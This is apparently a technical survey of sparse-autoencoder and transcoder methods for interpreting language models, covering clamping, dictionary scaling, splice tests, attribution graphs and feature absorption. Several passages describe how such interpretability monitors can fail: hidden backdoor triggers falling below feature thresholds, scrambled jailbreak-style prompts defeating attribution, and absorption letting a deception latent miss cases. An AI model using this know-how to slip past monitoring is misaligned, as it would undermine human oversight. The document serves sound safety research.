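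Clamping could also make the model more truthful. When a user asks Sonnet to forget a word, it normally replies that it has, although a transformer can't do this. A latent for inner conflict was active just before this reply. Clamping that latent to twice its maximum activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it.

Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of these latents. Sonnet's training text contains many descriptions of betrayal, flattery and killer robots, so they would expect the model to represent such things. A model that knows about lies may not be able to lie well, and even if it can, it may not do so. They also saw latents for dangerous or self-aware AI become active when someone asked the model about itself, but this could be because the model was about to explain that it is harmless. They say their work doesn't show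 that any of the latents are useful for safety.

Templeton and colleagues think the more important question is when the latents activate, for example whether they do so during jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). They also name two ways they might be misled, though they hadn't seen either happen. A different dictionary could group the fine-grained concepts around dishonesty differently and change the results. A latent's effect on the output also might not match the text that activates it.

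The dictionaries' training data contained no images and no conversations in Sonnet's chat format, yet some latents fired appropriately on both. The latent for insecure code, for example, fires on pictures of people bypassing security measures. This is good evidence that some latents keep their meaning well beyond the training data. It doesn't show that a latent never fires on an unrelated image, or that the dictionary reconstructs images as well as text.

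### What clamping proves

Successful clamping shows that a direction has a causal effect at the strength applied. The researchers labeled latents by looking at text that activates them, and the labels then predicted what clamping would do in contexts where the latents had been inactive.

But it doesn't follow that the model normally uses the latent. Clamping a latent to ten times its maximum can work even if its direction is only roughly right. If the latent's direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction the model uses, the clamp pushes the activation along the model's direction by twice the latent's maximum, which could easily be enough to change the output. Clamping to minus five times the maximum tests a state that the encoder can't produce, because it never outputs negative strengths.

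Clamping also provides no evidence that the dictionary is complete. The formula for y′ contains only one of the dictionary's directions, so replacing all the others with random vectors would not change the result of the Golden Gate Bridge experiment.

Switching off an active latent is a better test of whether the model uses it, because it removes activation that was present on that input. The researchers tried this with a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To answer "Sacramento", the model has to infer Los Angeles and California from Bryant. They switched off each active latent in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changed. The five latents with the largest effects responded to Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, his team. When the prompt asked instead for the team's biggest rival,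 the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, as expected.

These latents would have been hard to find by looking for strong activations. The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation across the prompt, and the California latent ranked 97th. Across this prompt and one about emotions, the correlation between a latent's activation and the effect of removing it was 0.12. The researchers admit that the Bryant example is somewhat cherry-picked and that they found no interesting intermediate steps on some other prompts. These results are still the study's best evidence that the model computes with these directions, though only for the prompts tested.

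(The latents also steered better than directions built from one or two examples in five of seven informal comparisons, but this is a weak baseline.)

### Which concepts get a latent

Clamping can't show which concepts the dictionary lacks, so Templeton and colleagues tested its coverage separately. They gave the model a short prompt ending in the name of a concept, such as the physicist Richard Feynman, and took the five strongest latents on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each latent from the text that activates it. A human rater then judged whether any of the descriptions identified that specific concept. "Mid-20th century physicists" would fail, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would be just enough to pass.

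Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The researchers then took between 100 and 200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. The chance that a name had a corresponding latent rose with its frequency along an S-shaped curve, from near zero for very rare names to near one for common names. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer names.

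In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when it occurred at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so this frequency was a little less than once in 12 million tokens. Adjusting for the number of live latents made the three curves of this chance against frequency nearly coincide.

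By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live latents, about 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If a latent also needs a fixed number of examples to form, the training data has to grow in proportion. Templeton and colleagues think the model may have orders of magnitude more features than they found. Finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet did, which they call untenable.

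An autoencoder can represent a concept without having a dedicated latent for it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The test could also miss a latent that ranked sixth. The autoencoders' training data resembled Sonnet's own, so the researchers can't tell whether a concept's frequency matters because the autoencoders saw too few examples or because Sonnet did.

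Reading through a model's list of features would still not be enough to check the model. A phrase that occurs only a few times in training, such as a secret trigger for harmful behavior, would fall far below the threshold. If its information were spread over several ordinary latents, a reader would have to know which combination to look for. In the abstract of a version they posted in May 2026, Templeton and colleagues concede that their set of latents is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the latents capture the model's computations.

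### GPT-4 and the TopK rule

The OpenAI group attacked two of the problems in the Sonnet dictionaries, shrinkage and dead latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the L1 penalty and fixed the number of active latents instead:

z = TopK(E(y − b))

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss can be the squared reconstruction error alone, without a penalty that shrinks the values toward zero.

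To prevent dead latents, "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" initialized each encoder row in the direction of its decoder vector and added a small loss that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Up to 90% of latents died without such measures, but only 7% were dead in the largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. It therefore had more live latents than the 34-million-latent dictionary for Sonnet.

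Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for the error of GPT-4 dictionaries trained until they stopped improving, where n is the number of latents and the error is the share of variance left unexplained:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first part shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the second doesn't depend on n. For k = 128 and 16 million latents, the two parts are about 0.05 and 0.18, for a total of 0.23. If the formula holds for larger dictionaries, adding latents would never bring the error below 18% at that k. Quadrupling k lowers this floor by only about a tenth, and the formula stops working when k gets close to the width of the residual stream.

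The researchers had not expected such a floor. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress. The fitted curve doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that adding latents alone may not produce a complete decomposition.

At a fixed k, autoencoders trained on larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the number of latents grew. When GPT-4 ran on its reconstructed activations, its loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

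Gao and colleagues also report that many randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic enough. They point out that automated scoring can miss this when a description is too broad. In one earlier case, a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description saying it fired on every "stop" scored well.

### Fixed budgets and thresholds

TopK gives every token the same number of latents, which Gao and colleagues call probably suboptimal. This could be a serious limitation for unusual inputs, because an activation made of more than k features must lose some of them. Allowing more latents after training doesn't solve the problem, because slightly more than k improved the reconstruction but many more made it substantially worse.

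Three other designs also reduce shrinkage, without fixing the number for each token. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their paper on shrinkage, use two sets of encoder weights:

z = 1[E₁(y − b) + c₁ > 0] × ReLU(E₂(y − b) + c₂)

The bracket is a gate for each latent, equal to 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rest of the formula sets the latent's strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the values that control the gate, so it no longer shrinks the strengths directly. In models with up to seven billion parameters, this gave similar accuracy with about half as many active latents.

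JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, is simpler. Each latent has one encoder value p and a learned threshold θ:

z = p if p > θ, otherwise 0

The JumpReLU loss directly penalises the number of active latents. For any single activation, that number changes in jumps as the threshold rises, but the average loss over many activations changes smoothly because a small increase cuts off only a few borderline cases. The researchers estimate the slope of this average loss from values close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK with the same number of active latents.

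Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the TopK limit to a whole batch of m activations:

z = p if p is among the m × k largest values in the batch, otherwise 0

Suppose k = 2 and the encoder values are 5, 3, 2 and 0.2 for one token and 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 for another. TopK keeps 5 and 3 for the first token, and 1 and 0.4 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. In the researchers' tests, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so that the code for one input doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

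A threshold puts no fixed limit on how many latents a complicated input can activate, which removes one obstacle to a decomposition that holds on every input. But researchers still set the thresholds on ordinary text, and a threshold that removes noise there could remove a weak but real feature on an unusual input.

### Open dictionaries in 2026

Outsiders can't inspect the activations of Sonnet or GPT-4, so most independent work uses dictionaries for open models. One of the largest collections is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025. It has JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). The dictionaries have from about 16,000 to a million latents, though the largest cover only four layers of each model. All have versions adapted to chat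 models. Some were trained from different random seeds, so anyone can check whether they agree. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

In May 2026, the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* released TopK dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models, with up to 128,000 latents and a k of 50 or 100.

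These dictionaries are all much smaller than those for Sonnet and GPT-4, and some leave much of the variance unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests of six dictionaries from Llama Scope, an older collection for Llama 3.1 8B. On Wikipedia text, they left 32% to 42% of the variance unexplained, with about 30 to 35 latents active per token.

The Qwen Team also removed activations with extreme norms from the training data because they made training unstable. In two of the models, these activations came mostly from the first token of a text, so the dictionaries for those models may be least reliable at a position that occurs in every input.

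## Putting the reconstruction back into the model: what the dictionary leaves out

The variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained could be noise that has no effect on the output, or something the model depends on. We can't tell which from its size, so researchers put the reconstruction back into the model to find out, as both of the 2023 studies did.

### The splice test

In a splice test, researchers replace the activation at every token with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the next-token loss rises above the unmodified model's.

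The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average it over many tokens. The unit is the nat, and a rise of one nat means p has typically fallen by a factor of about 2.7. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rise in perplexity from 25 to 40 on Pythia-70M, which is a rise in loss of ln(40/25), or 0.47 nats.

A figure like 0.47 is hard to judge by itself, so many papers report the share of loss recovered relative to zeroed activations, as Bricken and colleagues did for an MLP layer. This measure makes a dictionary look better than it is, especially for the residual stream. Zeroing an MLP removes one layer's contribution, but zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed up to that point. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats. The score is divided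 by the increase in loss from zeroing, so when that increase is on this scale, even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

The largest GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2% on this measure, even though the model using its reconstructions predicts no better than one trained with a tenth of the compute. Gao and colleagues report the score only for completeness. Researchers still use the zeroed baseline. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses it as one of three main measures.

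### Loss as training compute

The conversion to compute relies on a scaling curve. The loss of a language model falls with training compute C roughly as

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

where E is a floor that no amount of compute removes. If splicing in the reconstruction gives a loss of L, the equivalent compute is

C = (a / (L − E))^(1/b)

Suppose that E = 1.7, a = 0.3 and b = 0.15, and that C is a fraction of the original model's compute. The original model then has a loss of 2.0. If zeroing the residual stream raises the loss to 12, the two measures compare like this:

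| Rise in loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 98.8% | 1/10 |
| 0.30 | 97.0% | 1/100 |
| 0.55 | 94.5% | 1/1,000 |

These constants are only an illustration, but any curve of this shape flattens as the loss nears the floor, so the same rise in loss is equivalent to losing a larger share of compute for a good model than for a bad one. On this curve, a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 nats is equivalent to losing two-thirds of the compute, and a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 to losing more than 99.8%.

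Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, made this argument in 2024. He thought high scores for loss recovered had misled many people outside the field. He guessed that most autoencoders would reduce a model to between 1% and 10% of its effective compute, or less. The GPT-4 dictionary was the best he knew of. He also pointed out that a dictionary could miss half or even 90% of the model's features and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a nat.

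Leo Gao, first author of the GPT-4 study, basically agreed and called loss recovered misleading. He proposed judging dictionaries on explainability as well as reconstruction, where explainability means whether someone can state necessary and sufficient conditions for a latent to fire. Neel Nanda also accepted the point, but he usually reported the plain rise in loss because the right scaling curve is hard to find for most models. He guessed that dictionaries could be useful tools even if they lose a lot of effective compute.

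Nanda may well be right about usefulness, but his reply doesn't support the claim that the dictionary is a complete list of features. If GPT-4 running on its reconstructed activations is only as good as a much weaker model, then the reconstruction has lost or damaged whatever makes GPT-4 better than that model, and a safety reviewer would presumably want to see exactly that.

Researchers have since found ways to reduce the damage. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes fine-tuning the language model around a finished dictionary, which closes 30% to 55% of the gap in loss. The dictionary then fits the altered model better, but this is not evidence that it describes the original one. In some models, a single direction holds nearly all the variance, which inflates explained variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that ordinary dictionaries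 left 12% to 33% of the variance outside this direction unexplained, and that removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the splice damage by up to 44%.

### Dark matter

Some of the error might come from features that a larger dictionary would learn. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for the part of the error that more latents wouldn't fix. "Dark matter" is their name for the variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained.

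They fitted a linear function that predicts the error vector from the original activation. Such a function should be able to predict the error left by a missing feature. Suppose an activation is 3d₁ + 2d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the dictionary contains only d₁. The error is 2d₂, and a fixed matrix that projects the activation onto d₂ gives the exact error at any strengths of the two features. No linear function can reproduce the error left by a threshold. If the dictionary contains d₂ but the encoder drops it at strengths below 0.5, the error grows with the strength up to 0.5 and then falls to zero.

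The researchers ran the test on open dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the function on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the function did more than undo this shrinkage. If it had only done that, its predictions would have pointed in almost the same direction as the activations, and the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

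In the middle layers of both Gemma models, larger dictionaries with the same L0 had less linear error, but their nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across the whole range of sizes. The nonlinear error did fall when more latents could be active. In some other layers it also fell a little as dictionaries grew, but there were too few dictionaries to be sure. If the middle-layer pattern continues, larger dictionaries with the same L0 will never remove the nonlinear error. This could be one source of the floor in the GPT-4 scaling formula, although Engels and colleagues expect some linear error to remain at very large sizes too.

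Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear part of the error is just noise by adding each part of the error back to the reconstruction and running the rest of the model. Each part reduced the damage roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part does carry something that the model uses. They also trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from one original dictionary.

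The researchers kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower but better search for each code. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so thresholds like the one in the example are unlikely to be the main cause of the nonlinear error. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the model predicted between 4% and 14% of that error, and most of it is still unexplained.

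Another problem for a decomposition meant to hold on every input is that a larger dictionary still does worst on the same inputs as a smaller one. Enlarging the dictionary lowers the average error, but mostly by shrinking all the errors together. Engels and colleagues multiplied a small dictionary's error on each token by one constant, and this predicted a larger dictionary's errors well. The error on each token is easy to compute, so a monitor could raise an alarm when it is large, though a small error wouldn't guarantee that the code is right.

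### Several layers at once

Most splice tests replace the activations at only one layer. Someone who only wants to know which latents are active can use clean activations from every layer, without splicing in any reconstructions. But an account of how latents at one layer produce latents at the next must still hold when the model runs on reconstructions at several layers in the same forward pass.

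In *RESAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) replaced the residual stream at four to seven of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B with autoencoder reconstructions. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents, with an average of 160 active per token. With ordinary autoencoders, the loss rose by 1.591 to 2.371 nats, depending on how far apart the layers were. The geometric mean probability of the correct token therefore fell to between a fifth and an eleventh of its original value.

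One cause is that an autoencoder at a later layer receives an activation that the earlier replacements have already changed. It learned to encode clean activations, and these can look quite different. The researchers also suspected that the dictionaries were wasting latents on the same information, since the residual stream carries much of its content from layer to layer. They therefore fitted a linear prediction of each later activation from the earlier one, and trained the later autoencoder only on what the prediction missed:

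r = h₂ − (Ah₁ + c)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations at the two layers, and A and c are the fitted matrix and offset. To reconstruct h₂, they add the autoencoder's output to the prediction from the reconstructed h₁. With these residualized autoencoders, or ReSAEs, the loss rose by between 0.743 and 1.093 nats, about half as much as before.

When every ReSAE received clean activations instead, the rise was only 0.026 to 0.058 nats. In that mode, the last replacement overwrites the effects of the earlier ones on the residual stream, so the model's layers cannot amplify earlier errors. The gap between 0.03 and 0.7 therefore shows how little we can learn about a chain of reconstructions from a test on clean inputs.

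On Pythia-1.4B, replacing the activations at four layers at once with ordinary reconstructions did much less damage than the four separate replacements did in total, especially when few latents were active. This makes sense if the dictionaries lose some of the same information, since information lost at the first layer can't be lost again at the second. Because the damage doesn't simply add up, we can't predict the joint damage from single-layer tests.

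Explained variance doesn't reliably predict the damage to the model either. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between reconstruction error and the rise in loss when they compared dictionaries with the same sparsity. On Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs explained less variance than ordinary autoencoders (78% to 86%, compared with 82% to 90%), but with clean inputs they did less damage at every sparsity level. When the replacements ran in one pass, ReSAEs did less damage only with 160 or more active latents.

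### Transcoders and the replacement model

Even a perfect reconstruction would describe only the model's activations, not how the model computes one layer's activations from another's. A transcoder is a sparse network that takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so researchers can put it in the MLP's place. Its latents then stand for steps in the computation.

A cross-layer transcoder goes further. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer l is

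ŷₗ = W₁→ₗ a₁ + W₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Wₗ→ₗ aₗ

where a₁ holds the latent strengths at layer 1, and W₁→ₗ holds the directions that those latents write at layer l. This lets one latent do work that would otherwise need a chain of similar latents, one at each layer.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

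The researchers then built a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers but uses the transcoder in place of every MLP. They tested it on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. For the small model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of these cases, so it was wrong in the other half. The test excludes the easiest tokens, so agreement on all text could be higher.

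Agreement can be much higher on a narrow set of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that transcoders for a 0.6-billion-parameter model reproduced its top token 98.7% of the time, in a study of agent memory that used 50 prompts for each stage. This isn't a clean comparison, because the models and transcoders also differ. A high score on narrow inputs also means little for ordinary text, for the reasons that came out in the argument over Bloom's dictionaries.

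Newer transcoders still leave a lot out. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several versions for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. When every layer had ten active latents per token, more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained. Letting the layers share a total of 360 latents moved more of them to these middle layers, but reduced the unexplained variance there by less than two percentage points. Across all layers, the average unexplained variance was 27%.

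Zhuo and colleagues also tested a BatchTopK version. Its unexplained variance rose from 27% to 29% when they replaced the batch rule with fixed thresholds after training. They had estimated each latent's threshold from batches in which that latent was unusually active, so the thresholds were too high. The error was largest for rare latents, which unusual inputs may depend on.

### Attribution graphs and their error terms

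Since the replacement model is often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues don't use it directly to explain what the original does on a prompt. They build a local replacement model, which applies to that prompt only:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the scaling factors in its normalization layers, and every MLP output.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and hold the attention patterns and scaling factors at their recorded values.
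3. At each layer and token, add the difference between the recorded MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.

The result has the same activations and output as the original. With these values fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of linear effects from earlier ones. The researchers draw these effects as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs. The weight on an edge is the strength of the earlier node times its linear effect on the later one.

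In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each of which activates latents that promote the word's first letter, and these promote "DAG". The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove the nodes with little influence on the output. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes, which explain 20% less of the model's behavior.

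The error terms guarantee an exact match with the original model, whatever the transcoder has learned. Suppose that an MLP takes one number x and returns x², and that the transcoder returns 2x. For an input of 3, the MLP returns 9 and the transcoder 6, so the error term is 3 and the total is right. If we keep that error term for an input of 4, the total is 8 + 3 = 11 instead of 16. A new error term of 8 corrects the total, but we need the MLP's output to compute it. A transcoder that always returned 0 would also match the model exactly on every input, with error terms of 9 and 16 for these two.

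*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states the limit plainly: the local replacement model behaves like the original only on the given input. An exact graph for one forward pass is therefore no evidence that the same latents will account for the next one. (Circuits built from the model's own neurons, the subject of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), don't need reconstruction errors of this kind.)

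The share of the graph that runs through error terms matters much more. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes only through latents. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of each node's input comes from latents or tokens instead of error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. On one prompt, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. With a separate transcoder at each layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. The open library *CLT-Forge* (2026) reaches about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, while explaining 70% to 80% of the variance.

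The scores can collapse on an unusual prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled letters and mixed-up capitals, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error terms, which have no incoming edges, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the latents for refusal. They think this is unsurprising, given how far the prompt is from typical text, but it is a serious weakness for safety work because attackers choose unusual inputs on purpose.

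Fixing the attention patterns hides other steps. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a latent that marks the correct option. The graph didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step ran through attention.

Interventions are a better test than an exact match because they change the activations while the error terms stay fixed. When the researchers switched off latents in the original model, the effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. They also made the same changes in the original and local replacement models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the replacement model could get the size of the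 effects badly wrong, more so with larger dictionaries. The graphs therefore have some predictive value for nearby layers, but their predictions are much worse many layers away, even on the prompt they describe.

A transcoder can also produce the right activations through different steps from the model's. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole path with latents at the first layer. That makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up the representation in steps, the graph misrepresents its computation. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a different function from the model's, and could have large errors on inputs unlike that text.

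## The first-letter task and larger dictionaries: splitting, absorption and the question of atoms

Reconstruction error measures how much a dictionary leaves out, but a dictionary can fail even when that error is zero. A latent can have a clear label and fire only on text that fits the label, yet still not fire on some of the examples it seems to cover. This happens often, and more often in larger dictionaries, so it is also relevant to whether one right dictionary exists.

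### From splitting to absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace a broad one. For example, a larger dictionary may have latents for algebra and geometry instead of a single latent for mathematics. Bricken and colleagues, who first described this "feature splitting", saw a latent for base64 text split into three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

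Splitting does little harm if the narrower latents together cover the old concept. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens with a capital "L". Anyone looking for tokens that start with L can use both. They also found a more troublesome pattern they named absorption, where the broad latent remains but stops firing on certain examples, and a narrower latent fires instead.

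To find such gaps, they needed a concept with a known answer for every token, so they chose spelling. Their prompt gives the model a few words with their first letters, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word whose first letter the model must supply. They took the residual-stream activation at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter of the alphabet. For each probe, they found the latent with the most similar encoder direction.

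They scored probes and latents with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the specificity and sensitivity that Bricken and colleagues examined for the Arabic latent). No dictionary in Gemma Scope, an open collection for Gemma 2, matched the probes. When few latents were active per token, the letter latents tended to be precise but missed many words starting with their letter. They caught more of these words when many latents were active, but also fired on more words starting with other letters.

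In a layer-3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents, one latent seemed to stand for "starts with S" (F1 of 0.81). It fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word and the probe classified it correctly. A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. That latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly as the S latent normally does, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

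The researchers then switched off each latent in turn and measured how far the correct letter's logit fell relative to the average logit of the other letters. On "short", the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the S probe's direction from that latent's decoder vector, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the letter from the small component of the vector that lay along the probe's direction.

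The usual way of labeling latents would not reveal this, because the missing word is never among the words on which the S latent fires. A researcher who reads the text on which it fires will find words that start with S and will probably call the latent monosemantic.

Chanin and colleagues turned the case into a general test:

1. For each letter, find the latent or group of split latents that tracks it. Another latent joins the group if it raises the F1 of a small classifier by more than 0.03.
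2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For up to 200 of these words per letter, estimate the effect of removing each active latent.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at examples. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of open ones and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49, measured with the same method,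 for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

The test probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, and removing latents at the original word has little effect.

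### Why training rewards absorption

Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short". Suppose they are perpendicular unit vectors and each feature has strength 1 when active. If we ignore all other features, the activation on "shore" is p, and the activation on "short" is p + c.

With separate latents for p and c, the code for "short" is (1, 1), and the L1 penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. The autoencoder can instead give the "short" latent the merged direction

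(p + c)/√2

which also has length 1. Firing this latent at strength √2 gives exactly p + c, with a penalty of only 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good, so the saving comes at no cost.

The S latent must then output zero on "short" but still fire on "shore". Its encoder can do this with the row p − c, which gives (p − c)·p = 1 on "shore" and (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

Training can reach this solution gradually. If the "short" latent absorbs a share δ of the S direction, the S latent only has to supply the remaining 1 − δ, and the total penalty is

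(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

When the decoder vectors have fixed length, the penalty falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = ½ and 1.41 at δ = 1. Chanin and colleagues prove the equivalent result without fixing the length, and their penalty falls from 2 to 1.

The saving is possible only if the dictionary has a latent for "short", which helps explain why larger dictionaries have more absorption. TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, but absorption still helps them because using one latent instead of two leaves room for another that can reduce the error.

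Chanin and colleagues saw this in a simulation with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When they made one feature occur only when another did, the autoencoder learned the merged direction and the encoder row with a subtraction.

Absorption became partial when the parent feature's strength varied. The parent's latent fired at 0.22 when parent and child both had strength 1, and didn't fire when the parent's strength was 0.75. Even when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at only 0.67 on inputs with both. A latent can therefore fire weakly when its concept is fully present, because another latent represents most of that concept.

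Absorption directly violates the requirement that a latent keep its meaning on every input. Chanin and colleagues worry about its effect on monitors for bias or deception. A latent for deception could fail to activate on one kind of deception that has its own latent, and checking reconstruction error would not detect the failure, because the reconstruction is just as good. The decoder vector of the narrower latent still contains the missing information, but finding it requires already knowing which direction to look for.

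### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different problem, hedging, which occurs when the features are correlated and the dictionary has room for only one of them. The latent for that feature then includes part of the missing one, because this reduces the reconstruction error.

In one of their examples, a feature f₁ occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with a feature f₂ on another 10%. f₂ never occurs alone. The features are perpendicular, and both have strength 1. The autoencoder has a single latent, which reconstructs each activation by projecting it onto one direction.

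If that direction is f₁, the reconstruction is perfect when f₁ is alone and has a squared error of 1 when f₂ is present, for an average of 0.10. If the direction is 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂, the error is about 0.08 when f₁ is alone and 0.45 when f₂ is present. The average falls to 0.07, so training moves the direction toward the mixture. A higher L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, because f₂ appears only when the latent would fire anyway.

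If two features tend to avoid each other, the latent takes on a negative amount of the missing one. The two failures differ in several ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Features that have a latent | Both | Only one |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Part of the loss that rewards it | Sparsity | Reconstruction |
| Gets worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |

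To measure hedging in a language model, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. Any old latents that had been hedging should lose the part that the new latents now cover. They measured how far the old decoder vectors moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell sharply as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but never reached zero.

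In one case, a single added latent came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had included some of the concept of a style sheet link.

### Too few active latents

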